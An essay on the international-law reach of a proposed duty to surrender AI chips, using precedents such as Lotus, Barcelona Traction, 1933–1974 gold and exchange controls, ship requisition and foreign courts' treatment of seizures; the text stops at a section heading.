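# How far a duty to surrender AI chips can reach: nationals' hardware abroad and foreign subsidiaries

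## What a chip surrender duty demands and why its reach abroad is contested

A chip surrender duty legally requires the owner or holder of AI chips, the specialised processors used to train and run AI models, to declare the chips and to hand them over, move them or place them under monitoring. The idea comes from proposals for a treaty to halt or limit the development of advanced AI. A treaty binds states, but companies, universities and private persons own many of the chips, so each state that joined would need an implementing statute, a national law that imposes the treaty's requirements on private owners. No state appears to have enacted one for chips. Governments faced the same legal problem long before AI chips existed, when they ordered their citizens to give up gold, securities and ships in other countries and tried to direct the foreign subsidiaries of their own companies.

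*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a detailed version of the duty. It comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues for a halt to the development of superintelligence. Under Article V of the draft, each party would have 120 days from entry into force to find every covered chip cluster within its jurisdiction and consolidate it into facilities declared to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's supervisory agency. A covered chip cluster is a set of AI chips with more capacity than 16 H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one NVIDIA H100 accelerator. According to MIRI's plain-language *Summary* (May 2026), that much hardware cost roughly $500,000 in 2025 and is about what a well-funded university laboratory runs.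 Each party would also file a register of its clusters, with serial numbers where available, update it every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before any planned transfer of chips. Large data centres could stay where they are, under monitoring, while owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger facility and use them remotely. The draft does not require governments to take ownership, so the data centres could remain in private hands.

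Chips count as one cluster if they are in one place, if the links between the machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second, or if their operator has networked them to perform workloads together. Under this definition, ten H100s in Lyon and ten in Montreal that work on the same jobs could form one covered cluster across two countries.

### The situations a statute must sort

The draft obliges each party to deal with clusters within its jurisdiction. Each party's legislature must then name the covered persons, meaning everyone who has the duty under the statute. In this section, the home state is the state that issues the order, and the host state is the state where the chips are located. Six situations need to be addressed.

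- A citizen of the home state owns servers and keeps them in a data centre in the host state. Owner and order belong to the same state, and only the hardware is elsewhere.
- A company formed in the home state runs a site abroad as a branch, which is legally part of the company itself.
- The same company has instead set up a wholly owned subsidiary, a separate company under the host state's law, and the subsidiary holds title to the chips.
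- Two companies from different states own a joint venture in a third. Neither may be able to give it orders without the other.
- A home-state company rents chips abroad from a foreign owner. It may have exclusive use of them for years without ever owning one, or seeing one.
- A foreign company owns chips inside the home state.

The last case is the easiest, since the chips and anyone sent to collect them are on the home state's soil. A statute that covers "any person who owns AI chips" would, as worded, apply to all the other cases too, and would raise an objection in most of them. Limiting the statute to chips "in the territory" would avoid those objections, but an owner could then ship the hardware out before the deadline unless some other rule stopped the export.

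### Making law and enforcing it: the *Lotus* judgment

Lawyers distinguish a state's jurisdiction to prescribe from its jurisdiction to enforce. The first is its authority to make its law apply to given persons, property or conduct. The second is its authority to compel compliance by physical or official acts, such as a search, an arrest or a seizure. Analysis of both usually starts with a 1927 judgment about a collision at sea.

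On 2 August 1926 the French mail steamer *Lotus* and the Turkish collier *Boz-Kourt* collided on the high seas. The collier sank, and eight Turkish nationals died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested its officer of the watch, a French lieutenant named Demons, and a criminal court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine. The two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice. France argued that Turkey needed a basis for jurisdiction that international law recognised. Turkey replied that it could prosecute unless a rule of international law prohibited it.

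The Court strictly limited enforcement, holding that a state may not exercise its power in any form on another state's territory unless custom or a treaty permits it. It gave states more freedom to prescribe law, saying that international law leaves them "a wide measure of discretion" to apply their laws to persons, property and acts abroad, limited only by particular prohibitions. The judges split evenly, and the President's casting vote decided the case for Turkey.

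Read literally, the *Lotus* passage on discretion lets a home state legislate for any chip in the world unless someone shows that a rule prohibits it. In a bibliography on extraterritoriality, the Peace Palace Library (2019) wrote that states have used this discretion widely, in legislation, in their courts and even in connection with enforcement.

The opposing view is that a state may legislate only if it has a recognised link to the person, the property or the act. This view goes back to the judges who dissented in 1927. Loder wrote in *Dissenting Opinion by M. Loder* that no national law can bind outside the national territory, and that this follows directly from sovereignty. Altamira, another dissenter, accepted exceptions to territorial and national jurisdiction only where a treaty or a custom between states supports them. Most writers today require some recognised basis, which puts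 them closer to the dissenters than to the majority's language.

The facts of the case are another reason to use it cautiously. The majority treated the *Boz-Kourt* as equivalent to Turkish territory, and the offence had taken effect there. Turkey therefore had a territorial link, and the Court could have decided the case on that ground alone. The police also arrested Demons in Constantinople, so no Turkish officer went to France to get him.

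This disagreement matters less for a surrender statute than its fame suggests. Even the strictly territorial position, as the Court described it, allows exceptions for a state's own nationals and for crimes against public safety. On either view, then, a home state may legislate for its citizen's servers abroad. The disagreement matters when the owner is foreign, and in practice the most likely foreign owner is a domestic company's subsidiary. A drafter who wants the statute to be valid on both views has to find a link between the state and each covered person, and four such links are in common use.

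Territory is the strongest basis for jurisdiction, and it covers foreign-owned chips at home. It can also extend to acts committed abroad. The Court observed in *Lotus* that the courts of many countries treat an offence as committed at home if its effects occur there, even when the offender was abroad. A home state might apply the same reasoning to a dangerous model trained on chips abroad. But in *Lotus* a ship had already sunk, whereas an undeclared cluster has not yet affected anyone and never will if it is used only to render films.

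A state can bind its nationals, both citizens and companies, wherever they are. Nationality is the natural basis for applying the surrender duty to the citizen's servers and to the branch.

The protective principle covers acts by foreigners abroad against the state itself, such as counterfeiting its currency. Even Loder, who took a strict view of the territorial rule, mentioned a tendency to exempt offences against a state's security or credit from it. Supporters of a chip treaty could invoke this principle, since MIRI holds that the creation of superintelligent AI anywhere would threaten the national security of every state. But the statute would punish conduct far removed from that threat. A foreign university with twenty undeclared H100s has not attacked anyone, and a host state that does not share the fear will regard the chips as ordinary computing equipment.

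Universality, finally, allows any state to punish certain crimes, whoever commits them and wherever. Piracy is the oldest example. The principle depends on broad agreement among states that the conduct concerns all of them. No such agreement exists about possessing AI chips, and a treaty among some states would not create one for the rest. A treaty can supply the permission that Altamira demanded, but only among its parties. They can agree that each may legislate for its nationals' chips, or for its companies' subsidiaries, on the others' territory.

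### Companies, branches and subsidiaries

Nationality is simple for a person with one passport. For companies, the leading authority is *Barcelona Traction*, a dispute between Belgium and Spain that the International Court of Justice (1970) decided. Barcelona Traction, Light and Power was a holding company formed in Toronto in 1911. Its subsidiaries, three of them Canadian and the others Spanish, supplied most of Catalonia's electricity. In February 1948 a Spanish court declared the company bankrupt and ordered the seizure of its assets. Belgium claimed compensation from Spain on behalf of its nationals, who by Belgium's count owned 88 per cent of the shares.

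Belgium lost because the wrong, if there was one, had been done to the company, and the company was Canadian. The International Court of Justice relied on company law as national legal systems generally recognize it. Under that law, a company and its shareholders are separate persons with their own rights, and as long as the company exists "the shareholder has no right to the corporate assets". The traditional rule gives a company the nationality of the state under whose law it is incorporated and where it has its registered office. The Court acknowledged that some governments require further ties before they will protect a company, such as management in their territory or substantial ownership by their nationals, but it found no such test that states had generally accepted.

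The distinction between a branch and a subsidiary follows from this reasoning. A branch has no shareholders and no legal existence apart from the company, so it shares the company's nationality and its chips belong to the company. A subsidiary is a separate legal person with the nationality of the host state. It owns its chips, and the parent owns shares in it. An implementing statute that binds "nationals and companies formed under the law of this state" therefore covers the branch's chips but not the subsidiary's, even if the two are on the same street and the same engineers maintain both. Corporate groups choose between these forms for tax and liability reasons, so the distinction is unrelated to how much computing power each entity holds. In a joint venture, the two or more parents likewise own shares in the venture rather than its chips.

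Legislatures have two ordinary ways to close this gap. One is a control test, a rule that covers a foreign company because domestic persons own or control it. *Barcelona Traction* does not forbid such a rule, because the Court was deciding which state may complain about an injury to a company, not which state may give the company orders. The International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Barcelona Traction, Light and Power Company, Limited (Second Phase)*, an unofficial summary of the judgment, gives as one reason for the result the fear that protecting shareholders as such would let several states press competing claims and unsettle international economic relations. Control tests, however, carry the same risk. A joint venture with American, Japanese and Emirati parents could receive three surrender orders for one set of chips, in addition to any requirements of the host state.

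The other way is to give the order to the parent, which is a national, instead of the subsidiary. As the Court noted, shareholders who disagree with a company's decisions may change them or replace its officers in accordance with its articles and the law. A home state can require a parent to use those powers until the subsidiary hands over its chips. This may achieve nearly as much as a direct order if the subsidiary is wholly owned. It achieves less in a joint venture, where the other shareholder can refuse. In either case, the subsidiary's directors remain subject to the host state's law when they carry out the instruction.

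International law also has an exception for abuse of the corporate form. National courts sometimes disregard a company's separate existence, which is known as lifting the corporate veil, and the International Court of Justice accepted that international law allows this too in special circumstances. Its examples included fraud, the protection of creditors and the evasion of legal requirements or obligations. It also discussed the enemy-property laws of the two world wars, under which governments looked through companies to stop an enemy from hiding behind them, and described that practice as justified by necessity. A parent that sold its H100s to a new shell company abroad during the 120 days before the consolidation deadline would fit the evasion example well, and the MIRI draft separately commits its parties not to reassign chips to escape the duty. But most subsidiaries are ordinary businesses,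 and one that has owned and run a data centre for ten years would not fit that example. To reach such subsidiaries by lifting the veil, a home state would have to rely on something like the wartime argument and persuade others that the danger from AI is comparable to that of war.

In the ruling on corporate nationality, the judges agreed more on the result than on the reasoning. Fifteen voted to reject Belgium's claim and one dissented, but three of the fifteen relied on other grounds. Among those who accepted the main ground, Fitzmaurice (1970), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice*, said he was ready to go considerably further than the Court in limiting the "hegemony" of the company and its government. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that prepares codifications of international law, later drafted an article on diplomatic protection under which a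 company can in some cases have the nationality of a state other than the one where it was incorporated. A drafter can cite these sources to support a control test aimed at shell companies, but they offer little support for a test that covers every foreign subsidiary.

### Why an order to surrender is harder to obey abroad than a ban

Even if the home state has a sound basis for binding the owner, it still does not have the chips. A surrender duty requires the owner to hand them over, whereas most rules that states have applied to their nationals abroad have been prohibitions. For example, Article IV of the MIRI draft prohibits training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps by which developers measure the size of a run. A citizen living in the host state can comply by not starting such a run, without a permit or any other action by officials there. A customer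 with a contract for the model may sue, but host-state law will seldom require anyone to train it.

Most of the acts involved in surrendering chips take place where the chips are, and some need more from the host state than others. An owner can usually send a declaration from home, unless host-state law restricts the disclosure. Powering down a cluster may take only a single remote command, so, like a ban, it needs little from the host state. Monitoring in place needs more. The draft requires that inspectors have physical access to declared facilities, and suggests that a verification team should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours of an airport with scheduled international flights. Under the rule in *Lotus*, an inspector sent by the home state has no authority there unless the host state consents. Moving the chips out of the country needs the most, since carriers, customs officers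 and any export licence are all under the host state's law. The draft requires the sending and receiving parties to arrange routing, custody and receipt for international transfers with the Coalition Technical Body, but a non-party state where the chips are located has no such obligation.

A customer that rents chips faces a further obstacle, because it cannot surrender hardware that belongs to someone else. It can tell its home state what it rents and stop using the chips, but if it cancels the lease, the owner can rent them to another customer.

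Physical property abroad is harder to reach than paper, as the Spanish bankruptcy illustrates. The ordinary shares of two of Barcelona Traction's subsidiaries were outside Spain, so the court's officers took legal possession of them without obtaining the certificates. In December 1949 the trustees in bankruptcy obtained decisions that cancelled the shares located abroad and created new ones. A newly formed Spanish company bought the new shares at auction in 1952 and gained complete control of the business in Spain. This worked because the electricity business was in Spain and the certificates abroad were only evidence of who owned it. A state that demands chips held abroad may have the owner, the invoices and the owner's bank account within its borders, but the chips themselves are outside them and cannot be cancelled and reissued as the shares were.

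The state demanding the chips can then only apply pressure at home. It can fine the owner, seize other assets or prosecute a director who returns, and *Lotus* allows all of this because the enforcement happens on the state's own territory. This pressure works on an owner who is able to comply but unwilling. If the host state has refused an export licence, however, the owner can be punished at home for keeping the chips and abroad for sending them.

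## Duties to surrender gold, securities and ships held abroad, 1933–1974

Between 1933 and 1974 the United States and Britain ordered private owners to give up gold, foreign currency and securities, and the United States claimed the right to take its citizens' ships. Some of these duties covered property abroad. For gold and currency, a sale and a payment into the right account usually served the government's purpose. In a war or an emergency, however, the United States would need the ships themselves. A chip treaty also requires the hardware itself, because a cluster still exists after its owner sells it.

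### Gold at home and gold abroad

On 5 April 1933, during a banking crisis, *Executive Order 6102* (Roosevelt, 1933) prohibited the hoarding of gold coin, gold bullion and gold certificates, which were paper money redeemable in gold. Individuals, partnerships, associations and corporations had until 1 May to deliver their gold to a Federal Reserve Bank or to a commercial bank in the Federal Reserve System, which paid them the same amount in other US money. They could keep what they needed for industry or art, up to $100 in coin and certificates, and coins of special value to collectors. Gold held for foreign governments and central banks was exempt. The Treasury paid reasonable transport costs and could extend the deadline in cases of extraordinary hardship. Anyone who wilfully broke the order, and any company officer who knowingly took part, risked a fine of up to $10,000, up to ten years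 in prison, or both.

The order was ambiguous about gold abroad. It prohibited hoarding "within the continental United States", but its delivery clause covered all the gold a person owned and did not mention a place. On its own, that clause would have reached an American's gold bars in a London vault. The U.S. Treasury Department read the duty more narrowly in its *Gold Regulations* (1961), which describe the 1933 orders as requiring the delivery of gold "situated in the United States".

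In another order, in August 1933, Roosevelt barred most people from acquiring gold "in the United States" without a licence, so the restriction on purchases covered only home territory. According to the text published by the World Gold Council, the gold industry's trade association, the order also gave every owner and every holder of gold fifteen days to file a sworn return. The return had to give the amount of the gold, its location and the name of anyone for whom they held it.

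For nearly 28 years, therefore, Americans could lawfully own gold in other countries. Someone who had bars in London in April 1933 could leave them there, and someone who had only dollars could send them to London and buy gold. Export licences restricted taking gold out of the United States, but not buying more abroad. According to an estimate in the news magazine Time (1961), Americans held about $200 million of gold abroad by January 1961, or roughly 178 tonnes at the official price of $35 an ounce. A chip statute limited to home territory would leave the same gap even with a strict export ban, since an owner could surrender the old chips and buy new ones abroad.

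On 14 January 1961, President Eisenhower closed this gap with Executive Order 10905, which prohibited Americans from holding gold abroad. According to Time, they had until 1 June to sell it. Compliance was easier because owners could sell the gold in London without bringing it home. A sale to any buyer also met the government's aim, which Time described as preventing speculation on a devaluation of the dollar. A duty only to sell AI chips would achieve much less, because the buyer could immediately run the same cluster.

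The 1961 rules also treated foreign companies differently. The April 1933 order covered corporations regardless of who owned them. On the Treasury's reading, it applied to a foreign company's gold in New York but not to its gold in Zurich, even if every shareholder was American. The Treasury's regulations, as amended two days after Eisenhower's order, used a much broader definition of a "person subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", which included citizens, anyone resident or domiciled in the United States, and organisations formed or doing business under US law. It also covered any organisation, wherever formed, that such persons controlled, or in which they owned or controlled a substantial part of the shares, bonds or other obligations.

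This went well beyond an ordinary control test. A Swiss company could fit the wording because Americans owned a substantial part of its bonds, although bondholders usually cannot tell a company what to do. The definition of "hold" was just as wide and included any legal or equitable interest in gold, so an owner could not avoid the duty by putting the bars in a nominee's name. A drafter who borrowed that definition could probably cover a company that only rents its chips.

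The Treasury thus placed the duty on the foreign company itself. A host state could object that the company was its own national, and the reasoning of *Barcelona Traction*, nine years later, would support that objection. US embargo rules on foreign subsidiaries raised the same objection, and other governments resisted some of those rules.

*Time* expected the ban to be hard to enforce and probably to have little effect. The Treasury could punish an American for keeping gold in a Zurich vault, but it had no power to open the vault. The announcement did prompt London's biggest gold sales in months, and buyers took it as a sign that Washington was more worried about the dollar. It is unclear how much of the $200 million Americans sold by June. In July 1962, *Executive Order 11037* (Kennedy, 1962) let the Treasury license owners of collectors' coins abroad to keep, sell or import rare coins they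 had already acquired, but only until 1 January 1963.

Under the 1961 regulations, bullion that an owner should have delivered in 1933 was still due, and general permissions to hold gold did not cover gold that anyone had ever held illegally. A chip statute could apply the same rule to a hidden cluster, so that its owner would gain nothing by waiting for the deadline to pass.

The restrictions ended on 31 December 1974. The order published by the Office of the Federal Register (1974) revoked the order of August 1933 and the amendments of 1960, 1961 and 1962. The ban on holding gold abroad had lasted almost fourteen years.

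### British residents' gold and securities

Britain imposed its duties on residents and extended them to assets held abroad. During the Second World War, the Treasury used emergency regulations to take over residents' foreign securities to raise dollars. The Exchange Control Act 1947 made currency controls permanent, and British colonies passed their own versions. Uganda's *Exchange Control Act* (1950) empowers a minister to acquire certain securities and direct their sale.

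The World Gold Council's *Exchange Control Act, 1947* (1947) reproduces the sections on gold. They required every person "in or resident in the United Kingdom" who could sell gold, or any foreign currency that the Treasury specified, to offer it to an authorised dealer unless the Treasury let them keep it. The duty applied wherever the gold was held, so it covered a London resident's bars in Zurich.

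An offer above the authorised price did not count as compliance. If the owner made no proper offer, the Treasury could issue a direction transferring ownership of the gold to itself at once, free of any mortgage or pledge. It then paid the owner what a dealer would have paid. In proceedings for failure to comply, the court presumed that the owner had made no offer unless the owner proved otherwise.

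Vesting is attractive for a chip statute because it does not depend on the owner's cooperation. But for property abroad, it changes ownership only under the home state's law. Gold bars stay in the foreign vault, and courts later had to decide in disputes over ships and gold whether to recognise such transfers. The 1947 Act's custody power was narrower, since the Treasury could order someone to keep gold with a particular banker only if the gold was in the United Kingdom.

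Colonial laws are a useful guide to the British scheme for securities. The Gilbert Islands' *Exchange Control Ordinance* (1952), a law of the Pacific colony that is now Kiribati, follows the British Act closely, with the Governor or the Financial Secretary in place of the Treasury. Residents who held bearer securities or securities registered abroad had to keep the certificates with an authorised depositary, even when the certificates were in another country. The certificates could stay abroad with a foreign custodian, provided that it held them to the depositary's order and not in a locked box that only someone else could open.

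Until the owner complied, nobody in the colony could buy, sell or transfer the security, and nobody there could pay dividends or interest on it except to a depositary that had custody of the certificate. These restrictions put pressure on the owner without any action by foreign officials.

The arrangement resembles monitoring in place. A statute could let chips stay in a foreign data centre if the operator agreed to act only on the instructions of a custodian approved by the home state. This would require a willing operator and a host state whose law allowed it. The penalty for refusal would be weaker than for shares, because the owner of a cluster can go on using it or renting it to customers abroad, while an investor who cannot sell a share or collect its dividend at home has lost much of the share's value.

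### Ordering a resident to move a foreign company

Under section 30 of the Exchange Control Act, the Treasury dealt with foreign companies by ordering residents of Britain who had influence over them to use it, rather than by ordering the companies themselves. The Gilbert Islands version sets out the procedure, and the extracts that members of Parliament quoted from the British bill match it on the main points.

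1. The authorities checked whether the company qualified. It had to be a company formed under another law. Residents also had to control it, or be entitled to more than half of certain payments: the proceeds of a liquidation, the interest on its loans, the dividends on its preference shares or the dividends on its other shares. Any one of these was enough. Residents counted as controlling a company if together they could override its other owners.
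2. They served a written notice on a resident, stating what they wanted the company to do.
3. The notice could contain five kinds of demand. The company might have to supply information about its assets and business, sell gold or specified currency to an authorised dealer, pay a dividend, sell named assets in a stated way, or refrain from dealing in named securities.
4. The next question was what the resident could do. The duty applied if the resident, by acting or by refraining from an act, could make the company comply, remove an obstacle to compliance, or make compliance "in any respect more probable".
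5. The resident then had to do that act or refrain from it, unless the authorities gave permission otherwise.

Under the colonial ordinance, a person convicted on indictment faced up to two years in prison and a fine of up to three times the value of the property involved. If a company broke the rules, its directors were guilty too unless they proved they had not consented and had taken proper care. These penalties applied only to people in the colony or resident there, so a foreign director of the foreign company faced no penalty unless he visited.

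Other provisions closed ways around section 30. A resident needed permission to do anything that ended residents' control of a company, apart from ordinary sales on a recognised stock exchange. If a required act needed several people and only some of them were residents, each resident had to do all he could to get it done. That rule suits a joint venture with American, Japanese and Emirati parents. The American parent would have to vote for surrender and press the others to agree, but it would have met its duty even if they outvoted it.

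The ordinance also let the Governor treat a foreign branch, for selected purposes, as a separate company resident where the branch was located. A legislature can thus set aside the ordinary rule that a branch is part of its company. A chip statute would normally keep that rule, because the rule makes a foreign branch's chips easier to reach.

Members of Parliament debated the controller's duty on 9 December 1946, when the British bill was in committee. Their debate, recorded in Hansard (1946), the official record of Parliament, raised most of the objections that a chip statute would face. Braithwaite, an opposition member, asked what would happen if the company was in "Ruritania" and that country had strict exchange controls of its own. The Solicitor-General, one of the government's law officers, answered that the duty covered only what a person was able to do. Inability to comply would be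 "a perfect defence" if the Treasury prosecuted, but a belief that compliance would damage the company was no excuse.

Another member, Strauss, raised the case of foreigners living in Britain, whose own government might forbid what the Treasury demanded or even make it a crime. He asked for an exception in such cases. The colonial ordinance's version of section 30 contains no such exception, and the ordinance's duties apply expressly to people who are not British subjects.

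Much therefore depended on the meaning of "can", because a director may be physically able to sign an instruction that would be a crime in the host state. The Solicitor-General's answer about Ruritania suggests that he would have treated a foreign prohibition as making a person unable to comply, but the wording left the question to the courts. The drafter of a chip statute would do better to settle it in the text, because a host state that wants to keep the chips can create this conflict by refusing an export licence.

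Opponents also objected to the clause's reach. Roberts observed that preference shares often carry no votes, so the ownership tests might cover a company that no British resident could influence. Birch gave the example of a resident who might have to give a diamond necklace to a foreign director's wife, since refusing could make the company less likely to comply. Stanley asked how a criminal court could judge what would have made compliance more likely when the people to be persuaded were abroad and could not appear before it.

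Stanley also raised the problem of minority shareholders. A Londoner with 51 per cent of a company might have to make it pay a dividend for the Treasury's benefit, against the interests of the Ruritanians who owned the other 49 per cent. He could imagine nothing more likely to cause a quarrel with the Ruritanian government. Eccles predicted that foreign companies would stop inviting British businessmen onto their boards, and he wanted compensation for residents who suffered losses by obeying. A chip order would strengthen the minority's complaint, since a data centre company that surrenders its chips may have little business left.

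Dalton, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, replied that the clause was no stricter than Defence Regulation 5C, a wartime rule that he said had worked without the problems his opponents described. He promised to reconsider the clause, but its words about making compliance more probable apparently survived, since they appear in the Gilbert Islands ordinance six years later. Dalton's statement is useful evidence that the technique could work, but he was defending his own bill and gave no figures. The rule may also have worked unusually well in wartime because allied governments had reasons to cooperate.

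### Ships under foreign flags

A government can use gold and securities by selling them, but a navy short of transport needs ships that can sail. By the 1950s, many American-owned ships were on foreign registers. The U.S. Naval Institute reported in 1954 that Panama had the world's fourth-largest oceangoing fleet, after the United States, Britain and Norway, and that American interests directly or indirectly owned a substantial number of its vessels.

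Section 902 of the Merchant Marine Act 1936, now section 56301 of Title 46 of the U.S. Code, lets the Secretary of Transportation buy or requisition a vessel "owned by citizens of the United States", or take only the use of it. The power applies during a national emergency proclaimed by the President, or when the President has proclaimed that national defence makes its use advisable. It also covers ships on the US register and ships under construction in the United States. Ships owned by citizens are covered whatever their flag and wherever they are, so the section covers a tanker that an American company owns directly even if it flies Liberia's flag and is on its way to Rotterdam.

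Congress set a different limit for foreign-owned merchant ships. Under *50 USC 196*, the government may requisition them only while they lie idle in waters within US jurisdiction, and must pay just compensation.

Section 56301 does not clearly cover a ship that belongs to a Panamanian or Liberian company with American shareholders. For such ships, the government relied on a doctrine called effective US control. Planners counted certain American-owned ships registered abroad, mainly in Panama, Liberia and Honduras, as available in an emergency. The doctrine depended on the owners' promises and on the attitude of the flag states.

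The government obtained the promises through its control over ship transfers. Under the U.S. Code's *Control of Merchant Marine Capabilities* (2023), owners generally need government approval before they transfer a vessel to a foreigner. The government can attach conditions to its approval and punish a later breach as if the owner had transferred the ship without approval. The power to set conditions dates from a 1918 law. Before approving some transfers, while the ship was still American, the maritime authorities used this power to make the owner promise to keep the ship available to the United States in an emergency.

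The flag state's consent mattered because, under the *Lotus* majority's view of ships, American officers who boarded a Panamanian ship without permission would be exercising power on Panama's territory. Panama, Liberia and, to a lesser extent, Honduras had special agreements with the US Department of Defense, so the United States could expect them not to object.

It is unclear how secure this control was. A National Academies study with fleet figures for July 1959 simply assumed that American fleets under "flags of convenience" were under effective US control. There was good reason to want those ships, since only 206 of the 1,013 vessels in the privately owned US-flag fleet dated from after the Second World War, and a significant part of the American-owned tanker and dry bulk fleets flew the three foreign flags. The same study warned that domestic and foreign pressures might make it uneconomic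 for the owners to keep those flags. If the owners sold the ships to foreigners, the United States would lose its hold over them.

### Owner, controller and host state

The practical differences show up most clearly for a company whose wholly owned subsidiary runs 2,000 H100s in another country.

A statute modelled on the 1961 gold rules would place the surrender duty on the subsidiary. It would be simple to draft and would let the home state fine the subsidiary or seize any assets it had there. But the home state could do little to enforce the duty against a subsidiary with no assets, staff or customers in its territory.

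Applied to chips, section 30 of the British Act would place the duty on the parent, which could not escape it by selling the subsidiary. Because the duty depends on what each person can do, the same rule would work for a sole owner, a majority shareholder and a partner in a joint venture. The home state would also learn a good deal before any chips moved, since it could use the notice to demand details of the subsidiary's assets first.

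Both statutes would fail if the host state refused to let the chips leave or to admit inspectors. The ship arrangements dealt with this problem by securing the other state's agreement in advance. A chip treaty would similarly need an agreement with each host state on export, custody and inspection before the home state issues an order.

The home state can also obtain the owner's promise in advance, as the United States did with ships. A government that licenses chip exports could require a promise to return the chips or accept monitoring when a treaty takes effect. This condition would cover only chips exported after it was introduced, and it would bind the exporter more reliably than a later buyer.

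The flag states were also unusually easy to deal with. Panama and Liberia earned fees from their registers and probably had little use for an American oil company's tankers. A state hosting H100s may want them for its own companies, universities or armed forces, and if it has not joined the treaty, it has not promised to let them leave.

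## How foreign courts treat a state's seizure of property outside its borders, 1942–2003

The British Exchange Control Act 1947 let the Treasury make itself the owner of a resident's gold by issuing a direction. If the gold was in a foreign vault, the direction helped only if the courts there accepted the Treasury as the new owner. English and American judges have several times considered foreign governments' decrees that claimed property in London or New York, and they usually refused to give them effect.

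### Recognising a seizure and enforcing one

Courts look first at where the property was when the government took it. In *Luther v Sagor* (1921), the Soviet government had nationalised a company's timber mill in Russia and sold its timber to a buyer, who shipped it to England. The company sued in London to get the timber back but lost in the Court of Appeal, because Britain had by then recognised the Soviet government and the timber had been in Russia when that government took it.

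The same rule defeats a seizure of property abroad. Mok's University of Sydney case note, *Foreign Act of State and Public Policy Exceptions* (2005), quotes it from Dicey and Morris, the standard English treatise on conflicts between legal systems. A government's act affecting ownership counts in England if it was valid under the law of the country where the property was when the act took effect, "and not otherwise". English judges have rejected some seizures as intolerable even though the property was inside the taking state. They would not recognise Nazi Germany's taking of Jewish property or, in a 2002 decision, Iraq's taking of Kuwaiti aircraft after it invaded Kuwait.

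A separate rule stops courts from enforcing another state's penal, tax and other public laws. In 1935, for example, an English court refused to hand over securities in London that the Spanish Republic had confiscated from the former king, Alfonso XIII, because it regarded the confiscation as a punishment. A home state that sued abroad for chips could lose under either rule. The court might find that the state had never become the owner, or that granting the claim would enforce a foreign public law.

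### Norway's ships and a Dutch bank's gold

Only one English decision in this group gave effect to a seizure abroad, and it came during the Second World War. According to Briggs's *Learning the lesson of Lorentzen v Lydden*, the Norwegian government issued a decree on 18 May 1940, less than six weeks after the German invasion. The decree transferred to the state all registered Norwegian merchant ships outside occupied Norway, ships under construction for the fleet, and the shipowners' claims for money. It appointed Øivind Lorentzen, the Minister of Shipping, as "curator" to exercise these rights.

 

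In *Lorentzen v Lydden*, the curator sued Lydden, a London firm, for damages, alleging that it had repudiated a contract to charter a Norwegian ship. Lydden replied that the claim was a debt situated in England, so a Norwegian decree could not have transferred it to the curator. The judge, Atkinson, decided for the curator. He reasoned that the decree was not confiscatory, that Britain and Norway were fighting together for their existence, and that public policy and the respect states owe each other's laws both favoured giving the decree effect.

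The claim was only for money, so the decision did not require anyone to hand over a ship. Britain also had strong reason to want Norway's fleet under Allied control. A host state that wants to keep the chips on its territory would have the opposite interest.

A dispute over gold soon tested Atkinson's reasoning. Before the war, a Dutch bank had deposited gold bars worth about £2 million in London. After Germany invaded the Netherlands, the Dutch government moved to London and issued Decree A1 on 24 May 1940. The decree transferred the property of people living in the occupied Netherlands to the state for as long as necessary, so that the enemy could not benefit from it. On 3 July the British Board of Trade handed the gold to its Custodian of Enemy Property, who sold it for £1,984,120.

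In 1950 the Dutch government ordered the bank's property returned to the bank, which then sued in London for the current value of the bars. In *Bank voor Handel en Scheepvaart N.V. v Administrator of Hungarian Property* (1951) (lawyers often call it *Slatford*), the bank relied on the decree that had dispossessed it, arguing that the gold had become Dutch state property in May, so the gold was not enemy property in July and the Custodian had no right to take it.

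The judge, Devlin, held that the decree could not transfer gold in England. Mok explains that Devlin objected to Atkinson's approach because it would create a new head of public policy, use public policy to validate an otherwise invalid act, and make judges weigh the political merits of foreign decrees.

Wartime alliance cannot explain the different results, because the Dutch government was also an ally, Britain had approved its exercise of power from London, and its decree was protective. Mok suggests that hindsight made the difference, since Devlin decided after the war and Atkinson during it. That is plausible, but it would be little help to a government that needed a reliable rule before ordering its nationals to surrender chips.

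The bank did recover the sale proceeds, even though a Hungarian, Baron Heinrich Thyssen-Bornemisza, had owned all its shares and Britain's peace treaty with Hungary let Britain keep Hungarian nationals' property. Devlin held that the order implementing the treaty did not cover the gold, because a company's property does not belong to its shareholders. A chip statute covering hardware "belonging to nationals" could likewise miss the chips of a foreign company that one national owned outright, so it would need to mention control expressly.

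### The American test and the exception for agreements

American courts leave more room for a foreign decree. *Republic of Iraq v. First National City Bank* (1965), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, concerned the estate of King Faisal II. He died in the Iraqi revolution of July 1958, and five days later the new government confiscated the dynasty's property. Irving Trust in New York held $55,925 and 4,008 shares in a Canadian investment trust for him. Iraq sued the estate's administrator for the money and the proceeds of the shares.

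The court first held that the balance and the certificates were in the United States because, on the evidence, only an American court could make Irving Trust pay or deliver them. An American court would give effect to a foreign seizure of property in the United States only if the seizure was consistent with US law and policy. The court found that Iraq's seizure was not, citing the Constitution's protection of property and its ban on legislative punishment. It added that US policy recognised no "good" confiscation by decree, subject to a narrow exception.

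Faisal's nationality gave Iraq a basis for making a rule about his property abroad, but the Second Circuit held that this entitled the decree only to be considered. Similarly, a home state may have jurisdiction to make a rule about its national's servers abroad, but the host state's courts remain free to reject the transfer.

The exception came from an agreement the United States made when it recognised the Soviet Union in 1933. Under the agreement, the United States took over Soviet claims to the American assets of nationalised Russian companies, for the benefit of Americans who had lost property in the Soviet Union. The Supreme Court upheld these claims in *Belmont* (1937) and *Pink* (1942). The Second Circuit explained that the President's agreement had made the Soviet decrees consistent with US policy. Iraq had no similar agreement, and the State Department had left the matter to the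 courts.

A chip treaty could provide the same support. If the United States agreed to respect other parties' surrender orders, its courts would have a reason to give effect to an order covering chips in Virginia. Compensation would probably help too, since the court's objection was to confiscation. Neither the treaty nor compensation would oblige a non-party state to cooperate.

### Cuban music and the limits of public policy

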